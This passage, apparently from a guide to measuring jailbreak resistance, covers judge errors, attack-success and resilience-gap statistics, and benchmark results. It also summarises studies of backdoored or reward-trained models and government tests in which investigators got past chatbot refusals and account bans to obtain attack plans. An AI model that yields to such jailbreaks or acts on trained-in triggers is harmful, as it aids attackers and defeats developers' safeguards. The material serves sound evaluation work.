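A violation rate can't be negative, so the judge's error rates must have been different for the plain questions. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of safe answers would flag about that share even if a model never broke a rule. This judge flagged only 20.1% of the answers to the plain questions, so its false positive rate on them can't have been much higher than that. Chance might explain a gap of a few points in a sample of this size, but probably not one of almost ten.

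The likely reason is that safe answers to plain questions are easier to judge. Most are ordinary refusals, whereas more of the safe answers under jailbreak are vague, off-topic or partly in character. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals and 40% of other safe answers. Its overall FPR is about 3% if refusals make up 95% of the safe answers, but about 20% if they make up only half.

Using the same judge for both tests therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Goel and colleagues report no error rates for this judge on plain text questions, and the true difference between the two conditions depends heavily on what they were. The table keeps the share of missed violations at 17.1% and tries three values for the FPR:

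| Assumed FPR on plain questions | Corrected plain violation rate | Increase under jailbreak (to 19%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 0% | 19 points |
| 10% | 14% | 5 points |
| 5% | 19% | None |

The lower values are plausible. Goel and colleagues used the same judge model, with different instructions, for a related benchmark that combines text with images. On unaltered prompts, the judge missed 5.5% of violations and wrongly flagged 9.0% of safe answers. Judging those answers is a narrower task, so these error rates may not apply to text. If they did, the violation rate on plain questions would be 13%, and jailbreaks would increase it by about 6 points instead of the observed 20 or so.

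A judge's errors can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true violation rate of 50%. The judge catches 76% of the first model's violations and wrongly flags 16% of its other answers, while the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%. The judge is right about 80% of each model's answers, but the expected observed violation rates are 46% and 60%, so equal accuracy is not enough for a fair comparison. They also cite a real case in which two kinds of judge often mistook a safe behaviour typical of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models.

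### Checking a judge with a hand-labelled sample

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each jailbreak method. In a jailbreak diagnostic, this means people label a sample of answers for every combination of model and scenario family, plus a sample of each model's answers to plain questions. The labellers should see the guideline, the original question and the full answer, but not the judge's verdict, which could influence them.

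The sample has to include answers that the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise the tester can't find missed violations. Suppose a judge flags 300 of one model's 1,000 answers in role-play scenarios. People label 100 of the flagged answers, chosen at random, and confirm 70 as violations. They also label 100 of the 700 that the judge passed and find 4 violations. The estimated number of violations is

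300 × 0.70 + 700 × 0.04 = 238

so the corrected rate is 23.8%, compared with an observed 30%. This calculation doesn't borrow error rates from another model or another kind of scenario. The same labels also give the judge's error rates for this combination. It caught 210 of the estimated 238 violations, a TPR of 88%, and wrongly flagged 90 of the other 762 answers, an FPR of 12%.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty, especially about missed violations. If the sample of 100 passed answers could easily have contained 1 or 10 violations instead of 4, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 28% for that reason alone. A tester who needs a more precise figure should label more of the passed answers, since there are more of them and each violation found in the sample represents seven among all the passed answers.

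With three models and four scenario families, 200 labels for each combination comes to 2,400 labels, which would cost about $4,400 at the price Souly and colleagues paid. Goel and colleagues point to a cheaper method: stopping once the labels measure the judge's error rate precisely enough. According to the work they cite, this often needs about an eighth as many labels. They also suggest keeping a small, changing set of difficult answers, such as ones near the boundary of a rule, and running the judge on it before each release. This can reveal that an update has changed the judge's behaviour, but the tester still needs random samples to estimate its error rates on ordinary answers.

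## Calculating the result and comparing it with the plain refusal rate

After judging, the tester has two results for every question, one from the plain wording and one from the scenario. Testers summarise these pairs in at least four ways, which can give noticeably different figures for the same answers.

### Four rates from the same answers

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 plain questions. The model violates the guideline on 40 and refuses the other 960. The tester then asks all 1,000 again, once each, inside a scenario.

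| Plain result | Violation in the scenario | Refusal in the scenario | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 230 | 730 | 960 |
| Violation | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 255 | 745 | 1,000 |

The four rates are:

plain refusal rate = plain refusals / all questions = 960 / 1,000 = 96.0%

conditional violation rate = refused questions that produce a violation in the scenario / refused questions = 230 / 960 = 24.0%

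resilience gap = non-violating share when asked plainly − non-violating share under jailbreak = 96.0% − 74.5% = 21.5 points

attack success rate = questions with a successful jailbreak / questions attacked = 255 / 1,000 = 25.5%

The attack success rate is the highest of the last three because it includes 25 questions that the model also answered without a jailbreak. A researcher who attacked only the 960 refused questions would report 24.0% as the attack success rate, so a reader has to check which questions the rate covers.

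In this example every plain answer is either a refusal or a violation. If 30 of the 960 were harmless answers that didn't refuse, the plain refusal rate would be 93.0%. The non-violating share would still be 96.0%, so the resilience gap would not change. Subtracting a jailbreak result from the plain refusal rate would then mix two different measures.

The resilience gap is a net figure. With *a* for the questions that go from refusal to violation, *b* for those that go the other way, and *N* for all questions,

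resilience gap = (a − b) / N

Here the gap is (230 − 15) / 1,000. It can be zero even when many responses change. Suppose another model refuses 600 questions and violates the guideline on 400. If a scenario turns 240 of the refusals into violations and 240 of the violations into refusals, the gap is zero, but the conditional violation rate is 40%. Goel and colleagues therefore propose counting the changes in each direction. They interpret many changes in both directions as a sign that a model's ordinary safety and its resistance to attack are partly independent.

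Chance alone, however, can raise the conditional violation rate. Suppose the invented model violates the guideline half the time on 80 of the questions and never on the other 920. The first plain run would produce about 40 violations. If the tester asked everything plainly a second time, about 20 of those 40 would become refusals, and about 20 of the 960 refusals would become violations. The conditional violation rate would be 2.1% without any scenario, while the gap would be about zero because the changes cancel out. A second plain run shows how much of the 24.0% is due to chance. In this example, the scenario accounts for the remaining 22 points or so.

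Each figure also has a margin of error. For the resilience gap, the standard error is

√(a + b − (a − b)² / N) / N

which comes to 1.4 points in the example, for a 95% range of roughly 18.7 to 24.3 points. The range for the conditional violation rate is about 21.3% to 26.7%. These ranges cover only the luck of which questions ended up on the list. Judge errors and the choice of scenario can matter far more, and Chouldechova and colleagues likewise worry more about systematic mistakes in measurement than about sampling error.

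### What the MLCommons benchmark found

The largest published set of resilience gaps comes from the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark v0.5, released in October 2025. Goel and colleagues started with the 100 highest-ranked open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) on a public leaderboard and skipped those that failed to run, which left 39 text systems. MLCommons does not name them. Each system answered 1,200 plain prompts, then answered every prompt again under each attack tactic. On average, the share of non-violating answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack, a resilience gap of 19.8 percentage points.

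The last column of the table gives the drop divided by the plain share. This is the net fraction of originally non-violating answers that each category lost.

| Hazard category | Non-violating, plain | Non-violating, jailbreak | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the plain figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 | 29% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 | 29% |
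| Defamation | 81.8% | 58.5% | 23.3 | 28% |
| Non-violent crimes | 82.3% | 60.0% | 22.3 | 27% |
| Intellectual property | 88.1% | 65.9% | 22.3 | 25% |
| Privacy | 85.2% | 63.8% | 21.3 | 25% |
| Specialized advice | 84.9% | 64.6% | 20.3 | 24% |
| Sex-related crimes | 81.9% | 61.9% | 20.0 | 24% |
| Violent crimes | 75.2% | 55.9% | 19.3 | 26% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 77.3% | 59.2% | 18.2 | 24% |
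| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9% | 58.7% | 15.3 | 21% |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 | 11% |

Goel and colleagues conclude that no small group of categories is responsible for the overall drop, and single out sexual content as the exception. Part of the reason is that answers that were already violations can't add to the drop. Sexual content had the lowest plain score and the smallest drop, while hate had the highest plain score and the largest drop. The same problem affects comparisons between models, because a model that does badly on plain questions has less room to get worse. A small resilience gap is therefore a good sign only if the plain score is high.

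From the averages alone, the conditional violation rate, meaning the share of originally non-violating answers that became violations under jailbreak, can only be narrowed to between about 25% and 50%. It is about 25% if every plain violation remained a violation under jailbreak, and about 50% if none did. Goel and colleagues recorded a plain result and a result for each tactic for every prompt, so their data should be enough to calculate the exact rate.

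MLCommons also converts scores into grades by comparing each system's violation rate with that of a reference system. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* shows the limits of the bands:

| Grade | Share of answers judged to be violations |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Up to 23.1% |
| Fair | Up to 46.3% |
| Poor | Above 46.3% |

These limits imply that the reference system's violation rate was about 15.4%. On plain questions, three systems were graded Very Good and none Excellent. Under jailbreak, no system was graded higher than Good. Of the 39 systems, 35 received a lower grade under jailbreak: 29 dropped by one grade, five went from Good to Poor, and one went from Very Good to Fair.

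The grades are coarse, so a rise in violation rate from 23% to 24% would lower a system's grade, while a rise from 24% to 46% would not. The judge has a false positive rate of 29.7% on jailbreak prompts, so even a system that never broke a rule would probably be graded Fair.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* makes a stronger claim than the paper, that "All models were successfully compromised". Every system's score did fall, but Goel and colleagues say that their grades do not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The benchmark averages over all tactics, which gives the chance that one attack on one question works. Someone who tried every tactic on a question would succeed more often than that.

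A smaller part of the benchmark covered five systems that accept images. Each prompt pairs a picture with a short text, and the hazard appears only when the two are combined, as when a user shows a bottle of bleach and asks whether to drink it. Jailbreaks lowered the non-violating share from 83.3% to 58.0%. Because this part tested only two tactics on five systems, it mainly shows that the procedure also works with images.

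MLCommons planned to release v1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate judge, more languages and a public leaderboard. Its website still presented v0.5 as a draft release in June 2026, and v1.0 does not seem to have come out since. For now, the October 2025 figures are good evidence that common jailbreaks weaken open-weight models, but they are a poor measure of the size of the effect because of the judge's errors.

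### How extra tries raise the success rate

The invented model had one try per question. Many studies allow more, and count a question as a success if at least one try works. For a single question with a probability *p* of a violation on each independent try, the chance of at least one violation in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, as in the discussion of adaptive searches. Questions differ, so the expected attack success rate over *n* questions is the average of their separate probabilities:

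attack success rate after K tries = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K]

Here *pᵢ* is the probability for question *i*. The rate can only rise as *K* grows, so a tester can raise it without finding a better jailbreak.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that was misleading because one method had far more attempts than the other. Huang and colleagues had reported that their method, which varies the settings that control a model's randomness, succeeded on 89% of questions with Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, which searches for an effective string of characters. But their method generated 392 answers per question, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model then picked the most promising one. GCG's result came from a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%.

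Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They suggest it would have been fairer to count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search had worked. The original figures don't show which method would have done better under that test.

### Repeating the plain question 50 times

The same problem can affect the comparison between plain questions and jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per question but asked each plain question only once. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat each of the 160 published questions 50 times in its plain wording, at a temperature of 2.0.

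| Test on Llama 2 7B Chat | Tries per question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions (Chu and colleagues) | 1 | 31% |
| Plain questions (Chouldechova and colleagues) | 50 | 83% |
| Best published jailbreak (Chu and colleagues) | About 50 | 88% |

The best jailbreak seems to add 57 points when compared with one plain try, but it adds only 5 when compared with 50 plain tries. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60% on this model, so on these figures they did worse than repeating the question 50 times.

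Three things limit what can be concluded from the 83%. The two teams used different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most answers. Many of the 160 questions were not really harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, and a model may well answer a harmless question at least once in 50 tries. The temperature of 2.0 is also much higher than most users would choose.

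Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of non-violating answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 such answers 64% of the time. A tester who counts the best of many tries therefore needs people to check the flagged answers, or a judge with a very low false-positive rate.

Repetition should achieve much less with clearly harmful questions that the model almost never answers. If each try has a 0.1% chance of a violation, 50 tries have only about a 5% chance of producing at least one. The experiment shows that plain questions need the same number of tries as jailbreaks before anyone can tell how much better jailbreaks are than repetition. It doesn't show that they are no better.

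A diagnostic should run the plain questions again as a control, with the same number of tries, temperature and judge as the scenarios. Requiring ten refusals in ten tries before a question enters the test doesn't replace this control. A question with a 2% chance of a violation on each try would pass that rule 82% of the time, and 50 further plain tries would then produce at least one violation 64% of the time. Fifty tries with a scenario that has no effect would produce a violation just as often, and the tester could easily attribute it to the scenario.

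Suppose the tester tries each of the 960 refused questions ten times inside a scenario, and 400 questions (41.7%) produce at least one violation. When the tester asks each question plainly ten more times, 90 questions (9.4%) produce at least one violation. The scenario added about 32 percentage points. For an adaptive search, the equivalent control is one plain try for each round the search was allowed.

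Studies with different budgets can sometimes still be compared if the researchers publish the result of every try. If a question had *n* tries and *c* of them produced violations, the estimated chance of at least one violation in a smaller number of tries, *k*, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A question with 5 violations in 50 tries would have about a 69% chance of at least one in ten. This works for repeated tries of the same input. It doesn't work for an adaptive search, where each try depends on the ones before.

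The number of tries is also an imperfect measure of effort, because one try may be a short message and another a long conversation. The FAR.AI leaderboard instead ranks models by how much it costs to jailbreak them reliably.

### Reading a rate per attempt

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes some of the most current jailbreak figures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, using attacks in single messages and in conversations. Its measure is the "chance of a break within one attempt", where a break means that a model's safeguards failed. The three newest models with published results are:

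| Model | Released | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17, 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

With a 1.4% risk per attempt, the formula for repeated tries gives 51% after 50 attempts, assuming that every question carries the same risk and the attempts are independent. But the average could also be 1.4% because the model always fails on a few questions and never on the rest, in which case further attempts would add nothing. The table shows both extremes and one case in between.

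| How the 1.4% risk is spread | After 1 try | After 10 tries | After 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 1.4% risk | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| A tenth of the questions have a 14% risk, the rest none | 1.4% | 7.8% | 10% |
| 1.4% of the questions always break, the rest never | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Repeated attempts could even reverse the order of two models. If Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% came from a few questions on which jailbreaks always succeed, its rate would still be 5.7% after 50 tries, while GPT-6.2 Astra's could be as high as 51%. Nothing suggests that this is the case, and the lower rate per attempt is some evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to jailbreak. But only results for individual questions would show how well either model resists a persistent user.

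Gray Swan's public competitions show that success can be spread unevenly among attackers. In the competition held from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, achieved any. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of at least one break. Many of the participants without a break probably sent few messages, but skill and the choice of target must also have mattered, since the rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest.

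In the competition, an attempt is one user message. A rate of 2.8% would mean something different in a test that counts a whole conversation as one attempt. The tracker's figures also cover only attacks, so calculating a resilience gap or a conditional violation rate from them requires matching results for plain questions.

### Plain and jailbreak figures for other leading models

Developers and some outside testers test new models with both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. To see what the jailbreaks added, a reader needs the results of both tests on the same questions.

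Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) gives results for both plain harmful questions and jailbreak attempts, for an OpenAI model that is now a year old. Promptfoo, which makes testing software, ran the test the day the model was released. The other sources here give only one of the two results. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a result for openly harmful requests. OpenAI reports how often two of its models refused requests in jailbreak tests on cyberattacks.

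| Model | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Promptfoo | Baseline without jailbreaks | 4.3% of attacks succeeded |
| GPT-5.2 | Promptfoo | Single-message jailbreaks | 61.0% succeeded |
| GPT-5.2 | Promptfoo | Jailbreaks over several turns | 78.5% succeeded |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Openly harmful requests | 97.8% of answers harmless |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | 59% refused |
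| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | 91.5% refused |

GPT-5.2 looks safe on plain requests but does badly under jailbreak. The increase of 57 to 74 points is only a rough measure of the jailbreaks' effect. If the jailbreaks had more tries than the baseline, some of the increase comes from repetition. Promptfoo also describes the work as an early, targeted assessment and not a full security review.

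Subtracting figures in different rows makes sense only if the tester and the questions are the same. Taking GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% from Claude Mythos Preview's 97.8%, for instance, would mix two companies' models, two subjects and two measures, since a harmless answer need not be a refusal. Comparing OpenAI's two models is more reasonable. The share of requests the model didn't refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, which suggests a real improvement against the jailbreaks in that test.

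A new model can also do worse on one kind of test without doing worse on another. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 gave somewhat more undesirable answers to single harmful requests than its recent models, while its results in longer conversations were about the same as those of Mythos 5. The difference between the two tests would then shrink because results on the baseline test, single requests, got worse.

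The name of the underlying model is not enough to identify what someone tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A jailbreak result for one might not apply to the other.

Safeguards can also change between early testing and release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model, with different safeguards, tested before its public release on November 17. In one test, about evading screening, an early version with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, and an updated version then refused every request. All the versions with full production safeguards also refused every request. A table that identified the model only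 as "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore correctly show a refusal rate of either nearly zero or 100%.

### What a results table must state

A results table should contain enough for a reader to recalculate the rates and see what the scenario added. The counts matter most, because a reader can work out all four rates from them, but can't recover the counts from a single percentage. For the invented model at the start of this section, with made-up details for the rest, the table might look like this:

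| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Version 3.1, build of November 3, 2026; standard system prompt; filters off |
| Guideline | Developer's usage policy, version of October 1, 2026 |
| Questions | 1,000, each checked by two people against the policy |
| Scenario | One fixed role-play in a single message, the same for every question |
| Attempt budget | One try per question in each run; temperature 1.0 |
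| What counts as a success | An answer that violates the policy, whether or not it begins with a refusal |
| First plain run | 960 refusals, 40 violations, 0 other answers |
| Scenario run | Violations on 230 of the 960 refused questions and 25 of the other 40 |
| Second plain run (control) | Violations on 20 of the 960 refused questions and 20 of the other 40 |
| Conditional violation rate | 24.0% (95% range 21.3% to 26.7%), against 2.1% in the control |
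| Resilience gap | 21.5 points (95% range 18.7 to 24.3) |
| Judge | Name and version; error rates from hand-labelled samples of the plain and scenario answers; rates before and after correction |
| Harmless questions | 200, of which the model refused 6 when asked plainly and 31 inside the scenario |

If the tester uses several scenarios, the table needs a row for each scenario family and the share of questions on which at least one scenario produced a violation. If the tester allows more than one try, the table should give the rate after one try and after all tries. For conversations, it also has to state the maximum number of turns and whether a violation counts at any turn or only at the last.

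## What a violation found this way shows

A results table summarises many answers, but a developer or regulator may have to act on a single one. Suppose the homework tutor has written a finished report on *Treasure Island* during a role-play, and a person has checked the answer against the guideline. This proves that one particular input can make one version of the tutor, with the recorded settings, break its guideline.

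One violation found this way is enough to refute a claim that the tutor never writes finished reports. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of testing an "existence proof". Their criticism of attack success rates doesn't apply to it, because the tester is looking for examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of, and isn't trying to measure how common they are.

### Stronger claims and the evidence they need

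Whether ordinary users will meet the behaviour depends on what they type, so a violation found through a jailbreak doesn't show that they will, though people often claim it does. A role-play that a tester refined over ten rounds reveals little about pupils who have never heard of jailbreaks. The best evidence would be a sample of real conversations judged against the same guideline.

Tests written to resemble real use are the next best evidence after records of real use. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, tested ten popular chatbots by posing as users who signalled an interest in violence. They modelled the conversations on a range of real attacks in the US and the EU. Tests like these can show how chatbots respond to such users, but only the companies'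 records could show how many there are.

A violation found this way does not by itself show that one model is safer than another. If testers find a violation by model A and none by model B, they may only have spent longer on A. Comparing the two models' safety requires the matched tests described earlier.

Showing that an answer gives real help to an attacker is harder, because it requires a comparison with what the attacker could do without the model. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say such outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Experts cited in the same article say that a biological attack would still take significant expertise. The public availability of the information is relevant but doesn't settle the question, because finding, checking and combining it can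 take a long time. A controlled trial would be better evidence. One group would plan a task with the model, a similar group would plan it using only ordinary search tools, and experts would grade both sets of plans. For dangerous subjects, the researchers could substitute a harmless task of similar difficulty.

The most ambitious claim is that the model is disposed to violate the guideline, and that this disposition was hidden because the model refused plain harmful questions. Researchers interpret jailbreak results in at least three ways relevant to this claim.

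### Three readings of the same result

Jin and colleagues write that GUARD's scenarios make a model "reveal hidden non-compliance". They reason that a refusal of the plain question never established compliance. However, in the same sentence they describe the scenarios as "forcing" the model, and forcing a model can also produce behaviour that would not otherwise occur.

MLCommons grades safety and jailbreak resistance separately, as independent characteristics. Goel and colleagues explain that developers often handle resistance to attacks separately from a model's core alignment, and that a system can be strong in one but not the other. On this reading, the tutor's refusals are still good evidence of how it treats pupils who ask openly, and the role-play measures its resistance to attacks.

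Treating the plain and jailbreak scores as independent is more a decision about grading than a finding. In the benchmark's averages for 12 hazard categories, the two scores are closely correlated (r = 0.86, or 0.82 without the outlying category of sexual content). This could be because some categories had harder questions or stricter judging, which would lower both scores. A proper test of independence would compare the two scores across the 39 systems.

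For Chouldechova and colleagues, a success rate is an estimate of a probability, and that probability is defined only once the tester has stated a threat model:

M = (s, D, C)

Here *s* is the rule for which answers count as a success, *D* is the distribution of harmful questions that attackers might ask, and *C* is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. Changing any of the three changes the quantity being estimated. A bored pupil with five minutes and an expert with $1,000 belong to different threat models, and the tutor might do well under one and badly under the other. On this view, the tutor has no single level of vulnerability.

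These readings conflict less than they appear to, because they partly answer different questions. There is still a dispute over whether a scenario reveals a tendency or creates the behaviour. A text jailbreak always reveals something in a weak sense, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model would have responded to that input in the same way before anyone tried it. The stronger claim is that the model has a general tendency to violate the guideline, which many different inputs could bring out. The alternative is that this scenario put the model into an unusual state that hardly any other input would produce.

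### Evidence from models altered on purpose

Two papers from 2026 are useful here because the researchers altered the models themselves and so knew what they had hidden in them.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, to answer ordinary questions about subjects such as health and car maintenance in one of three characters: evil, sycophantic, or prone to inventing facts. They then gave the original and altered models the same harmful requests, framed to suit the character. They counted an answer as a success only if it contained something usable, such as working code or step-by-step instructions. The success rate was 0–1% on the original models and 45–81% on the altered ones.

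In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to adopt the character only when a trigger, such as a rare word, came before the user's message. With the trigger and a matching prompt, the success rate was 44–95%. Without the trigger, the models refused 92–97% of harmful requests, so a plain refusal test would have given little hint of the problem.

"Reveal" is a fair word for what the jailbreaks did in these experiments. The same prompts had almost no effect on the original models, so the prompts alone can't explain the violations. But Su and colleagues had trained the tendency into the models. Other jailbreaks work on models without that training, so a successful jailbreak isn't evidence of a hidden character.

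Su and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks raised activity along an internal direction associated with the evil character. They compared the model's activity during successful harmful answers and failed direct requests. A model writing harmful text would probably differ internally from one writing a refusal, whatever the cause, so this comparison adds little evidence. Su and colleagues describe the internal evidence as correlational.

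Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, made two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe in three separate ways: training them to imitate harmful answers, rewarding them for harmful answers of their own, and suppressing the internal direction for refusal that Arditi and colleagues had identified. All three methods changed the models' parameters, whereas a jailbreak scenario changes only the input, so the results apply to jailbreak diagnostics only by analogy.

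All the altered models scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness, but they differed in other ways. Kabir and Tiganj asked them whether the harmful requests broke safety policy and ought to be refused. The rewarded models judged this about as well as the originals did, even though they complied with such requests. The models trained by imitation had largely lost the ability. The researchers also added an instruction to reflect on safety before answering, with these effects on harmfulness:

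| Model | Training | Asked directly | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Reward | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen | Imitation | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama | Reward | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama | Imitation | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the instruction works much better on rewarded models than on those trained by imitation. This is true of Qwen, but the two Llama models responded about equally, and the one trained by imitation ended up with the slightly lower score.

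The rewarded models also agreed to almost anything. They claimed to have done things they had no means of doing. On a test with questions about things that don't exist, the rewarded Llama made up an answer 97.0% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the original. A little further training cut this to 2.0%, but the model's compliance with harmful requests fell only from 80.7% to 75.6%. Its tendency to say yes to impossible requests was therefore at least partly separate from its tendency to comply with harmful ones.

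The study covers two small models, without repeat training runs or fully matched training settings. Even so, it shows that models can give equally harmful answers for different internal reasons. Jin and colleagues may be right that a particular model was non-compliant all along in the stronger sense, but the violation alone can't establish this.

### How to tell revealing from creating

The amount of pressure the tester needed is a useful clue. If a change of tense or a one-line pretext is enough, the original refusal covered very little, and it is reasonable to say that the jailbreak "revealed" the violation. If the violation appears only after a long search, the scenario probably contributed more. Jin and colleagues' experiments suggest that the scenario matters a great deal in GUARD-JD. The success rate on GPT-4 fell by 37.0% without the role that writes the scenario and by 42.8% without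 the role that suggests improvements.

Testers can record pressure as the number of tries, the round in which the first violation appeared, or the cost. The pressure needed can be low. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that $24 was enough to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked across the cyber domain. Some of the jailbreak's components came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

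Agreement between unrelated scenarios is another clue to where the weakness lies. Suppose a tester puts each of 500 refused questions into a role-play, a translation and a professional pretext, and each scenario produces violations on 20% of them. If the failures were independent, about four questions (0.8%) would fail in all three. If 60 do, the weakness probably lies in how the model handles those questions rather than in any one scenario. Before concluding this, the tester should read the 60 questions and their answers, because harmless questions whose answers a judge keeps flagging by mistake would produce the same pattern.

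A tester can also try the scenario on other models. GUARD-JD's scenarios usually worked on other models too, which suggests that many models share a weakness.

The tester can also ask the model in a fresh conversation whether the request breaks the guideline. If the model says yes but still violates the guideline inside the scenario, it can recognise the problem, and the failure probably comes after that recognition. Kabir and Tiganj caution that such self-assessments may not be robust safety signals, because further training can change them separately from the model's behaviour.

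Most results will probably fall between the two extremes. Reporting how much pressure was needed and how many kinds of scenario produced violations is more informative than declaring that a model is or isn't disposed to violate its guidelines.

### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested the four most used public chatbot platforms in a way that resembles a jailbreak diagnostic. The platforms were Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO randomly assigned each one to one of two types of attack, one meant to cause mass casualties and the other economic harm. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) lists each platform's results under a letter from A to D.

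The requests triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of information and suspended accounts. The investigators then got past these safeguards with common techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

The tests show that all four platforms, as they were in spring 2026, could be made to give this kind of help. This is stronger evidence than a violation by a model tested on its own, because the investigators faced the filters and account rules that protect the public products. The expert checks also make it unlikely that the plans merely sounded convincing.

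The tests don't establish a success rate. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran the experiment once on each platform. All four tests succeeded, but that would happen about 6% of the time even if each had only a 50% chance of success. A single success is compatible with almost any rate for that platform. GAO also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so the 12-hour figure doesn't show how long another person would take.

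Nor do the tests provide a ranking. The platforms faced different tasks, and GAO did not disclose which one produced which plan.

The plans also contained no new information, according to GAO. GAO is concerned that the platforms combined existing information into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". This is a plausible answer to the argument that the material is public anyway. But to measure the time saved, GAO would have to compare its investigators with similar people working without a chatbot, and its summary of the method describes no such group.

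The four companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, update their safeguards and use several layers of protection. All of them said they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. The results may therefore not apply to the current products, although only new tests could show how much has changed. GAO's Kevin Walsh told reporters that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk. The tests support his statement about danger for the spring 2026 products, but a single round of tests can't show whether the risk is growing.

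### What to do with a finding

The tester should first confirm the violation by repeating the exact input in fresh conversations, perhaps ten times, and recording how many answers break the guideline. Even one violation in ten tries is a real finding, but a developer needs to know the rate to reproduce the problem and test a fix. A second person should read the full answers against the guideline. If the test used a bare model, the tester should also check whether the same input works on the public product.

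The next step is to rate the violation's severity, which depends mainly on how much harm the answer could do, how much skill or money it took to obtain, and how many other questions the same scenario gets the model to answer. A finished book report is a minor violation even if any pupil can get one, while usable help with a weapon is serious even if it appears only once in a thousand tries.

A finding that seems harmless can turn out to be serious. OpenAI describes two security flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit, but later got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the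 systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. These were partly conventional software flaws, not jailbreaks in the sense used here, but jailbreaks can also become more serious when combined. Testers should therefore keep findings that seem harmless and reconsider them when new ones turn up.

The tester should then tell the developer privately before publishing. Goel and colleagues recommend coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security. The tester gives the developer a fixed period to respond, typically 30, 60 or 90 days, and may publish when it ends, or earlier if everyone agrees. The delay gives the developer time to protect users, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the report. The tester can get credit even if the developer never replies. Some professional organisations in AI research have adopted similar restrictions,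 and papers that don't comply risk rejection or retraction.

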